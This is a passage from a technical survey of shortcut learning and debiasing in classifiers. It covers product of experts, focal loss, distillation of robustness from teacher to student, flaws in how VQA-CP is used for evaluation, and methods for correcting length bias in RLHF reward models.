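They applied this measure to models trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER with debiased focal loss, the product of experts and confidence regularization. The biased models were classifiers that used hand-chosen features or only part of the input, TinyBERT, and Utama and colleagues' shallow BERT. The table shows part of the MNLI results, with means and standard deviations over five random seeds. The HANS columns give accuracy on non-entailment items only.

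| Training | Compression, shared words | HANS, shared words | Compression, unbroken run | HANS, unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, no MNLI training | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 6.5 ± 3.0 |
| Product, TinyBERT trained first | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 5.5 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 13.2 ± 4.2 |
| Product, overlap features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 65.3 ± 4.8 | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 1.8 |
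| Confidence regularization, shallow BERT | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 14.2 | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 18.4 ± 5.9 |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 9.7 | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 28.4 ± 6.6 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 74.0 ± 5.8 | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 57.6 ± 9.6 |

Ordinary training on MNLI makes word overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method makes it easier still. Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of a single method by raising the $\gamma$ of focal loss from 1 to 4, and compression rose with $\gamma$ for both features. This is the cleanest evidence that stronger debiasing leaves the bias more accessible, because the other comparisons also change the method or the biased model.

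The evidence that more robust models encode more bias is weaker. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated each debiased model's gain on its challenge set with its compression score, for seven combinations of bias and dataset. Six correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the seventh, for negative words on MNLI, was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, too few for any of them to be significant at the 5% level.

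Some individual models are also exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularization lowered the compression score for shared words from ordinary BERT's 4.6 to 4.2 and raised HANS accuracy on the matching items from 48.4% to 62.0%. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On SNLI it rose much more, from 3.48 to between 4.41 and 5.24, although accuracy on the hard split never improved by more than 2.4 points.

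### Whether encoding a bias means using it

A probe can find information that the final layer ignores. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) raise this objection in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, so they study what debiased models predict instead of what their vectors contain. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge part of the objection, writing that greater extractability is "not necessarily a bad trait", since information about negation may help a model generalize. Debiasing was only meant to stop the model from treating "not" as a sign of contradiction.

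Extractability could also rise because the model has overcorrected. A model has to detect word overlap to count it as evidence against entailment. The experiment with $\gamma$ would fit this explanation, because a high $\gamma$ can make the main model treat a cue as evidence against the class it indicates. A probe can't distinguish an overcorrected model from one that detects the overlap and ignores it. A better test would be to delete the overlap information from the vector and check whether the predictions change, but Mendelson and Belinkov did not do this.

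On nine standard probes for linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, the debiased models scored about the same as ordinary BERT. The increase in extractability is therefore fairly specific to the biased features. The results refute the claim that these methods remove the bias from the representation, but they do not establish how much the debiased predictions depend on it. The remaining bias could still matter if someone retrains the final layer on data with the same bias.

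### Replacing one shortcut with another

Ravichander and colleagues built datasets with two planted shortcuts and debiased BERT against only one of them. The second shortcut stands for a bias that nobody has noticed. Three of their six tasks use pairs of number sequences. In one, the model decides which sequence starts with the larger number, and in another, whether the first five numbers of either sequence add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. The other three tasks use English sentences and test synonyms, logical "and" and "or", and what pronouns refer to.

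The first shortcut is a single word or number that indicates the label, while the second depends on whether the two inputs match. In the synonym task, the model compares a sentence such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" with the same sentence ending in "illness". For the first shortcut, changing "hate" to "like" indicates entailment and changing it to "love" indicates non-entailment. For the second, the researchers add "What we think" or "What we believe" to the start of each sentence, and matching additions indicate entailment.

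Ravichander and colleagues then counted how often a model's prediction agreed with each shortcut. They designed the datasets so that a model unaffected by a shortcut should agree with it about half the time. Ordinary BERT agreed with the first shortcut 85% to 99% of the time. Weighting and the product of experts reduced this to between 47% and 50%, so both methods appear to have fully removed the model's reliance on that shortcut. The next table gives agreement with the second shortcut, averaged over five seeds. Its last column gives accuracy on examples with neither shortcut, first for ordinary training and then for the product of experts.

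| Task | Ordinary | Weighting | Product | Confidence regularization | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% / 94.0% |
| Larger sum | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 83.0% / 80.8% |
| Divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% | 49.9% / 50.0% |
| Synonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 67.6% / 70.1% |
| Logic | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 100.0% / 93.8% |
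| Pronouns | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 50.2% / 50.6% |

Example reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the second shortcut in all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues say that debiasing consistently has this effect, but confidence regularization reduced reliance on the second shortcut in three of the tasks. Confidence regularization was also less effective against the first shortcut. The model trained with it still agreed with that shortcut 68% of the time on pronouns, though on synonyms it agreed only 42% of the time, which means it leaned against the shortcut.

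The theory behind the product of experts predicts that the main model will switch from the shortcut the biased model captures to a second one. The main model learns from everything the biased model misses, so it learns the second shortcut as if it were real evidence. A model that has switched will score well on a challenge set that reverses the first shortcut but leaves the second intact.

The switch to the second shortcut was most complete on tasks BERT could not do. Without shortcuts, BERT did no better than guessing on divisibility and pronouns, so after debiasing it could rely only on the second shortcut. When the researchers removed that shortcut from the training data, accuracy on these two tasks stayed near 50% even with debiasing. On comparing first numbers, accuracy rose from 86.7% to over 95% with both weighting and the product. Debiasing can therefore help a model learn a task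 within its ability, but comparing first numbers was the only one of the six tasks that clearly improved.

These datasets are small and artificial, with at most 20,000 training examples, and real datasets may not contain a second shortcut as convenient as a planted one. The result does not seem specific to BERT, since DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, behaved similarly on the three English tasks. As Ravichander and colleagues added more wrong labels to the synonym task, models trained with weighting or the product relied more on the second shortcut.

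### Two shortcuts in pictures

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same problem in image classification. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as trucks. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the label, for example an alley behind an urban car. A second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches the label in 95% of the images. These two shortcuts are independent given the label, so neither matches it in only 0.25% of the images.

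The table shows how many points accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy when one or both shortcuts are wrong. *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* use a network's early behavior to find exceptions to the shortcuts, without shortcut labels in the training data. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the group of examples with the highest loss, needs such labels.

| Training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
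|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| *Just Train Twice*, first model trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| *Just Train Twice*, first model trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

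Each method that targets one shortcut makes the model more vulnerable to the other. With *Just Train Twice*, one extra epoch changes which shortcut gets worse. After one epoch, an ordinary network's predictions match the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes are mainly on images where the background shortcut fails. After two epochs, both figures are close to 71%, and the mistakes also include images where the object shortcut fails. Assuming that networks learn shortcuts early therefore doesn't help much if they learn different shortcuts at different times.

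Group DRO, given labels for both shortcuts, reduced all three losses, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer for each type of edited image, such as one with a swapped background. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points and kept in-distribution accuracy at 96.7%, but it requires someone to know the shortcuts and how to edit them. The problem was milder on ImageNet, a large collection of natural images, where *Learning from Failure* increased the loss from changed backgrounds by only 0.42 points, from 5.19 to 5.61.

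Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical explanation for a simple linear classifier. Suppose the real evidence has strength $s_c$ and each shortcut $j$ that the model still uses has strength $s_j$. If the real evidence points to the correct class, the model is right exactly when

$$s_c + \sum_{\text{correct shortcuts}} s_j - \sum_{\text{wrong shortcuts}} s_j > 0$$

Suppose the real evidence has strength 1 and the background and the object each have strength 2. If only the object is misleading, the total is $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$, and the model gets the image right. Once training removes the background shortcut, the background no longer offsets the object, so the total falls to $1 - 2 = -1$ and the model gets the same image wrong. If both are misleading, removing the background shortcut raises the total from −3 to −1, but the model still gets the image wrong.

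In this model, removing a shortcut can lower accuracy for one group of images, but never for the worst group. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since every method in the table did better than ordinary training when both shortcuts were wrong. Alavi's theory assumes that randomizing shortcuts in the training data removes them completely. In a simulation where only half of the training examples had randomized shortcuts, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. The theory also doesn't cover biased models directly, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the methods in UrbanCars.

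*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found a similar side effect with social stereotypes. It tested four mitigation techniques on ten language models, and reducing one kind of stereotype often strengthened others. Those stereotypes are a different problem from dataset bias in a classifier, but the result is another reason to test for biases other than the one being treated.

### How VQA-CP rewards the opposite answer

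A challenge set can also favor a method because researchers know how the set was made. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) describes three problems with how researchers use VQA-CP v2, the dataset on which learned-mixin and RUBi made their largest gains.

The first problem comes from how its creators split the data. They grouped questions by answer and by one of 65 types, defined by the first few words, then assigned whole groups to training or test. An answer that is common for a question type in training therefore tends to be rare for that type in the test set, so the test distribution is roughly the inverse of the training distribution.

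Suppose the answer is "yes" for 90% of the training questions of some type and 10% of the test questions of that type. A program that looks only at the question type could invert the training frequencies, answering "no" at random 90% of the time and "yes" otherwise. It would get $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of these test questions right. A program that answered "yes" 90% of the time, as in training, would get 18%.

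Teney and colleagues tried this kind of random guessing and an ordinary model that always rejects its own first choice. They report that such simple baselines, including random answers, beat the best published methods on some question types. A gain on those types therefore doesn't show that a model uses the image. Clark and colleagues gave their biased model for VQA-CP exactly the question type that determined the split, so learned-mixin had information about the source of the shift that it would not have for an unknown bias.

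The second problem is that VQA-CP has no official validation set, and most researchers chose their settings on the test set. Clark and colleagues acknowledged choosing the strength of learned-mixin's entropy penalty this way. They suggested tuning on data with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets came with such data. They selected strengths of 0.03 for HANS, 0.36 for VQA-CP and 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD, so a value that works on one dataset may be far too weak or strong for another. Teney and colleagues found that such choices, including when to stop training, have a very large effect on yes/no and number questions, the types where learned-mixin and its penalty gained most.

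The third problem is that researchers usually measure in-distribution accuracy on a second copy of the model, trained on VQA v2, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers. The answers there are more balanced, so a method that learns to avoid common answers has less to avoid, and the second copy's in-distribution accuracy looks better than that of the model trained on VQA-CP. Researchers could instead test the same model on both distributions by holding out some of VQA-CP's training questions, as Niu and Zhang did for Introspective Distillation.

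### What a sound test needs

Researchers need a shifted test set that they did not use to choose the method, its settings or the stopping point. If tuning requires shifted data, it should come from a different set. Held-out training data can serve for some choices, and Teney and colleagues note that a few earlier groups used it for early stopping or tuning. But relying on it risks losing robustness. In Curriculum Debiasing, the setting with slightly better MNLI accuracy removed the entire benefit on HANS.

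The test should also cover several biases, both separately and together. An average score or the worst group's score alone can hide the kind of trade-off that UrbanCars revealed. For each bias, it helps to include examples where the shortcut is right, wrong or absent. A model that does better when the shortcut is wrong than when it is right has probably overcorrected. Poor accuracy on examples without any shortcut suggests the model has not learned the task.

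Even a broad set of tests covers only the biases that someone thought to include. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts. Good results on tasks from other sources can make an unknown shortcut less likely, but they can't rule one out.

Finally, each result needs repeated training runs, because a single run of each model can't show whether a difference between them is due to chance. Over Mendelson and Belinkov's five seeds, ordinary BERT averaged 38.9% on HANS's non-entailment items with shared words, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. Confidence regularization scored 14 points higher on average, but with this much variation the difference could easily be chance. The 35-point gain from focal loss with a jointly trained TinyBERT is very unlikely to be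 chance, since it is about four times its standard error.

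## Whether distillation passes robustness on to another model

Researchers who have debiased a large model may still need a smaller one for practical use, and they often produce it by distillation. A student that matched a robust teacher on every possible input would be equally robust. But the student learns from the teacher's outputs on a limited dataset, where the shortcut usually gives the teacher's answer. It can therefore match most of those outputs by using the shortcut, whatever evidence the teacher used. A small student may also lack the capacity to use that evidence.

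### Two comparisons for each student

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained three models for each debiasing method and pair of model sizes: a large teacher, a small model without a teacher, and a student of the small size. The student used the same debiasing method and also learned to match the teacher's logits.

Comparing the student with its teacher shows how much less robust the smaller model is. But small models may be less robust under any kind of training, so Cheng and colleagues also compared the student with the model of the same size trained without a teacher, to isolate the effect of distillation.

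They used two families of language models, BERT and T5, and two of image models, ResNet and ViT, with five sizes of each. The BERT models range from 2 layers to 24. The language datasets were MNLI, with HANS as its challenge set, and QQP, with PAWS as its challenge set. The image datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the shortcut.

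For the two image datasets, out-of-distribution accuracy means accuracy on the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and shortcut.

Five of the eight debiasing methods are for text. Two are products of experts, one with a hypothesis-only biased model and one with a two-layer BERT. The other three are AttentionPoE, which applies the product to attention weights; KernelWhitening, which tries to separate robust from spurious features in the sentence representation; and Curriculum Debiasing. The three image methods are σ-Damp, which scales the loss by a temperature; DeepFeatReweight, which retrains only the last layer; and PerSampleGrad, which samples training examples according to the size of a biased model's gradients. Cheng and colleagues also included ordinary training, and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

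### How much of the loss comes from size

On average, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary data and 7.3 points below them on out-of-distribution data. They scored 1.4 points higher on ordinary data than models of the same size that were debiased directly, without a teacher, but the two groups differed by only 0.7 points on out-of-distribution data. Most of the 7.3-point gap would therefore probably exist without distillation.

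Some effects were larger than the averages. On text, adding a teacher changed out-of-distribution accuracy by at most about a point, but on images, the models without a teacher did better on the worst group for most pairs of sizes, by as much as 7.5 points.

A larger teacher did not reliably produce a more robust student. For the smallest students under ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with the next size up increased the spurious gap (in-distribution minus out-of-distribution accuracy) from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student cannot learn everything a large teacher offers, and that the debiasing loss and the distillation loss may conflict.

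Students did best relative to their teachers when the two were similar in size. This is partly expected, since a student nearly as large as its teacher should be nearly as accurate under any training. The two also agreed more often when they were closer in size. When they disagreed, the student was sometimes the one that was correct.

Two other studies support the view that size matters more than distillation. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with four models of 66 million parameters. Two of the four, DistilBERT and MiniLM, had learned from BERT on general text before training on the task, and the other two had no teacher. None of the models was debiased.

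| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109 million parameters | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 84.5% | 51.9% |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 84.2% | 53.4% |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8% | 51.6% | 84.4% | 52.6% |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 81.6% | 52.2% | 85.8% | 54.7% |

All four small models score close to chance on HANS, with or without a teacher. Du and colleagues conclude that compression itself plays a significant role in the loss of robustness, because the distilled models lose more than the others relative to their ordinary accuracy. But the difference is small and nearly disappears when the distilled models are compared with the first six layers of BERT.

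In a more recent preregistered experiment on a very different task, Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, trained models to identify which of 102 web services had produced an encrypted connection. Abbasi planted a feature that indicated the correct service with a known reliability, then measured how far the F1 score fell when the feature was wrong instead of right. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the students about 101,000.

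| Reliability of the planted feature in training | Teacher | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

When the shortcut was less than fully reliable, both small models depended on it almost twice as much as the teacher did, and distillation made hardly any difference. Abbasi had predicted that the distilled student would depend on the shortcut more.

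He also trained students that never received the planted feature but learned from a teacher that relied on it. Their F1 score did not change, but their calibration error was 0.0086 higher than that of students whose teacher had learned no shortcut. A biased teacher can therefore make a student overconfident even when the student has no access to the shortcut. The effect is small, and these results come from three seeds and one week of validation data.

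### Activations and circuits

Cheng and colleagues compared the internal activations of students and teachers, using centered kernel alignment, to find out where they diverge. This measure is high when two layers represent the same examples in similar ways, even if their widths differ. On ordinary data, the student's early, middle and late layers resembled the corresponding layers of the teacher. On out-of-distribution data, the middle and late layers matched less well. The student had apparently learned to process familiar examples as its teacher did, but not examples where the shortcut fails.

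They also estimated how much each attention head and MLP layer raises or lowers the final logit. Attention heads move information between positions in the input, and MLP layers transform the information at each position. The attention heads had a moderate positive effect in the teachers but a negative effect in the students.

This reversal could come from the difference in size between teacher and student, and not from distillation damaging the attention heads. Attention heads also had negative effects in models debiased without a teacher, where only the last MLP layer had a strong positive effect. Comparing distilled and undistilled models is more relevant, and it shows that distillation shifted influence away from attention and toward the MLP layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the student only has to match the final logits. However, they did not restore the teacher's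 pattern in a student to see whether the student became more robust, so the internal differences may be a result of lower robustness and not its cause.

### When the original labels bring back the shortcut

Distillation often combines the teacher's probabilities with the original labels. Results in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) indicate that this can undo some of a teacher's debiasing. Tiwari and colleagues debiased the teachers with Group DRO, which needs group labels, and distilled them into smaller models, ResNet-18 for images and DistilBERT for text. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

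| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 91.4% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| Student size, ordinary training | 33.8% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 14.1% |
| Student size, Group DRO | 81.1% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 47.5% |
| Distillation with equal weight on labels | 67.9% | 62.0% | 69.1% | 46.2% |
| Distillation without labels | 84.9% | 84.4% | 74.0% | 51.0% |

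Leaving out the labels improved worst-group accuracy on every dataset, by 17 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA. Training on the labels pushes the student toward the shortcut as much as ordinary training does, whereas the debiased teacher's outputs are less correlated with the shortcut.

Even without labels, distillation did not consistently beat applying Group DRO directly to the small model. It was better on Waterbirds and MNLI and worse on the other two datasets. The MNLI results are also doubtful, because DistilBERT's average accuracy with ordinary training was only 50.7%, whereas Du and colleagues got 82.3% from the same model on the same task.

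### Subtask distillation with planted digits

A student can learn a shortcut even from a teacher that does not use it. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) showed this in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*. Subtask distillation extracts a small specialized model from a large general one. Their teachers could recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the students had to learn only five, all wading birds.

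The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some or all of the images. Each kind of bird had its own digit in the training data, such as 0 for spoonbills and 1 for flamingos, but the digits were random in the test data. The teachers had never learned this association, and their accuracy stayed above 97%. But a student could reproduce the teachers' outputs on the training images from the digits alone.

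The simplest of the five distillation methods matches only the teacher's output probabilities. The other four also match its internal layers. One of these is SubDistill, which Chormai and Montavon had developed with other colleagues. It first finds the part of the teacher's activations most relevant to the subtask, then minimizes

$$\left\| V(a_S - \mu_S) - U^\top (a_T - \mu_T) \right\|^2$$

at several layers. Here $a_S$ and $a_T$ are the student's and teacher's activations, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are their averages. $U$ selects the relevant part of the teacher's activations, and $V$ rotates the student's activations to line up with it.

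The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 20%.

| Teacher and student | Images with digits | Outputs only | Other three layer-matching methods | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 0% | 90.8% | 91.3–92.3% | 93.6% |
| | 50% | 83.9% | 86.9–91.6% | 91.7% |
| | 100% | 45.6% | 52.0–61.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101 to MobileNetV4 | 0% | 90.0% | 90.5–91.3% | 96.8% |
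| | 50% | 62.7% | 63.3–75.1% | 92.7% |
| | 100% | 32.0% | 28.4–30.7% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 91.9% | 93.3–95.7% | 96.4% |
| | 50% | 72.7% | 73.3–76.8% | 92.1% |
| | 100% | 24.0% | 24.3–28.5% | 58.3% |

When every training image contained a digit, the output-only students lost most of their accuracy. For the two more difficult pairs, three of the four layer-matching methods did little or no better than output-only distillation, so matching internal layers was not enough by itself. SubDistill lost less, but its accuracy still fell by 30 points for one pair and 38 for another.

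Chormai and colleagues confirmed the cause by altering one patch of the image at a time and measuring the change in the student's output. In the fully contaminated setting, students trained on outputs alone depended mainly on the corner with the digit. Of the three methods in this analysis, only SubDistill produced a student whose reliance on patches correlated positively with the teacher's.

At 100%, the digits are as reliable as the planted clues that made every debiasing method fail on SNLI and MNLI, yet SubDistill still does much better than guessing because the teacher's activations supply outside information about which parts of the image matter. The teacher's outputs supply much less of it.

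The researchers chose the strength of layer matching and the stopping point using validation images with random digits. Someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have such images. All the methods had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the accuracies may be too high. None of the methods was designed to remove a shortcut. A digit in the corner is also easier to separate from the real evidence than most natural biases.

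### Why distillation helped on HANS in 2020

In Utama and colleagues' ablation of confidence regularization, self-distillation alone raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by about three points. This appears to contradict the later experiments, in which students usually lose robustness. Part of the explanation is that Utama and colleagues used a teacher and student of the same size, so the student lost no capacity.

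Their teacher was also an ordinary BERT. The student became more robust than its teacher, so it cannot simply have inherited the gain. More likely, soft targets discourage a model from becoming extremely confident, including on examples where the shortcut works. Du and colleagues found a similar gain when they distilled an ordinary BERT into MiniLM on MNLI. MiniLM's accuracy on HANS rose from 51.4% to 53.7%, still below the teacher's 59.8%. Distillation can therefore make a student more robust even when its teacher has not been debiased.

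The two studies also used different baselines. Utama and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary training, which left plenty of room for improvement. Most of Cheng and colleagues' baseline models had already been debiased, and the distilled students were more confident than those models. Confidence regularization lowers confidence instead, and it builds the debiasing into the targets, so no separate debiasing loss can conflict with distillation. But Cheng and colleagues did not test it, and they mainly studied distillation that matches logits, so we cannot tell from their results how well a teacher trained with confidence regularization would pass on its robustness, or whether matching internal layers would help.

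### Remedies for lost robustness

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways to improve the transfer. The first was to train both teacher and student on better data. For text, they used generated examples filtered to weaken spurious correlations, and for images, they used data with groups of equal size. The second was stepwise distillation, where each model teaches the next smaller one until the student is the intended size. The third was to start the student from the teacher's weights, using only the first few layers if the teacher was larger.

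The table shows how far students were from their teachers, in points.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Reported difference in spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Stepwise distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Teacher's weights as starting point | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The last column is inconsistent with the other two. A student that is 5.1 points worse than its teacher on ordinary data and 7.3 points worse on out-of-distribution data should have a spurious gap only 2.2 points larger than its teacher's. The reported differences are instead close to the sum of the two accuracy columns. Subtraction would give a difference of 3.1 points with better data, which is larger than with plain distillation because the better data helped more on ordinary examples.

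The out-of-distribution column is safer to rely on. All three remedies reduced the shortfall there, and better data reduced it most. That smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily mean the students became much more accurate, because the new data also changed the teachers. Balancing the image groups also requires someone to know the shortcut and label it. Stepwise distillation doesn't, but it requires training every model in the chain.

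Du and colleagues had earlier adapted the idea behind confidence regularization to compression. They soften the teacher's probabilities with an exponent $d$, as Utama and colleagues do, but obtain $d$ without a biased model. They prune BERT to five sizes and measure how much the loss on each example varies among them. They treat examples with low variance as easy and give them a smaller $d$, which makes the targets softer. On MNLI development data, this division into easy and hard examples matched that of Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier 82.8% of the time.

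With these targets, MiniLM scored 57.8% on HANS, against 53.7% with plain distillation from the same teacher. Softening every target equally gave 53.8%, so most of the gain came from varying the softening between examples. Accuracy on MNLI also rose, from 83.1% to 83.7%. Du and colleagues did not tune the method on HANS, which makes the result more credible. However, MiniLM remained two points below its undebiased teacher.

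Tiwari and colleagues instead look for the shortcut in the student's own early layers. After each epoch, they train a small classifier to predict the label from an early layer. Where this early readout is right, the example keeps a weight of 1 in the distillation loss. Where it is wrong, the weight is

$$e^{\beta c^{\alpha}}$$

where $c$ is the difference between the readout's two highest probabilities, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, a wrong readout with a difference of 0.9 gives a weight of about 37, while a difference of 0.1 gives only 1.5. Confidence is important here because only 10% to 20% of the readout's mistakes are on examples from the worst groups. The readout serves the same purpose as a biased model, but it changes as the student learns.

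This method raised worst-group accuracy to 89.8% on Waterbirds, 89.6% on CelebA and 78.3% on CivilComments. These scores are 4 to 5 points higher than those from distillation without labels, and close to or slightly above the teacher's. The method needs no group labels for the training data, but the researchers used group labels for the validation data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

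Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, also assume that networks learn shortcuts early. They save a copy of the teacher from early in its training, then push the student's features toward the finished teacher and away from the early copy. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, their method beat plain distillation for nine of ten teacher–student pairs, by at most 1.33 points. Results on corrupted images were mixed. The teachers were not debiased, so the experiments do not show whether the method would preserve a debiased teacher's robustness.

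## Known biases in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback to train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer people preferred. It is therefore a classifier, and it can learn shortcuts as other classifiers do. The best-known shortcut is length. If people preferred the longer answer in most training pairs, the reward model may learn to favor length instead of quality, and the policy may then write longer answers that are no more useful.

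### Adding reward differences

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for two answers. Most reward models represent the probability that people prefer the first answer as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and are trained with cross-entropy on the recorded preferences.

Suppose a biased model that receives only the lengths of the two answers gives them rewards $s_1$ and $s_2$. With two classes, the product of experts adds the two models' log-odds, which here are the reward differences:

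$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big((r_1 - r_2) + (s_1 - s_2)\big)$$

If the biased model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.7, its reward difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Suppose the main model's reward difference is 0.5, also in favor of the longer answer, which alone would give a probability of 0.62. The differences add up to 1.35, so the combined probability is about 0.79. If people preferred the longer answer, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the main model's reward difference falls from 0.38 to 0.21. If they preferred the shorter one, it rises from 0.62 to 0.79.

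The main model learns only what the biased model leaves unexplained, so longer answers lose their average advantage whether people preferred them for their length or for the extra information.

### A product of experts against length bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied a product of experts to reward models. Their main model had 7 billion parameters and their biased model 560 million. They trained the two together, giving the biased model a higher learning rate and adding random noise to its input so that it could detect the text's length but not its meaning. They then trained a policy on the main model's rewards alone.

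The table gives the average length of the policy's answers on a dataset of conversations about being helpful and harmless. The unit is probably characters, since some averages exceed the 512-token limit per answer.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | With an ordinary reward model | With the product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

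The product prevented slightly more than half of the increase in each case. With ties counted as half a win, its answers won against those from ordinary training 57.5% of the time when humans judged and 59.6% of the time when GPT-4 judged. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the human evaluation used few samples.

The results are weaker evidence that the biased model isolated length. That model received the whole text, and its accuracy in predicting human preferences was within one point of the main model's in every comparison. With BLOOMZ, the biased model reached 66.6% and the main model 67.5%. A model that had learned only length would probably do much worse, so this one must have learned a good deal about quality too. The main model also kept some of its bias. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA. The paper's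 formula also takes logarithms of the rewards, even though rewards can be negative, so it is unclear how closely the implementation follows the sum above.

### Correcting the rewards after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each reward is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they collect many scored answers and use local regression, which predicts the reward at each length mostly from answers of similar length. They then subtract the predicted rewards, $\hat{r}$, from the comparison:

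$$(r_1 - r_2) - (\hat{r}(\text{length}_1) - \hat{r}(\text{length}_2))$$

For example, suppose two answers differ in length, and answers of the first one's length score 0.8 higher on average than answers of the second one's length. If the first answer's reward is only 0.5 higher, subtracting the average gap of 0.8 gives a corrected difference of −0.3, so the second answer is preferred.

The biased model in this method predicts the reward model's own score, whereas the one in the product of experts predicts which answer people prefer. The method can therefore correct a bias that the reward model has exaggerated beyond what the human preferences support. It also needs little computation, processing 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

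Huang and colleagues tested ways to correct length bias in 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, each with a known better answer. The best method subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character and then applies local regression. It raised the average score by 3.11 points, though four models got worse by up to about a point. Local regression alone reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023, while the penalty alone reduced it only to 0.209. A fixed penalty is hard to set because reward models use different scales, and it makes some models favor short answers.

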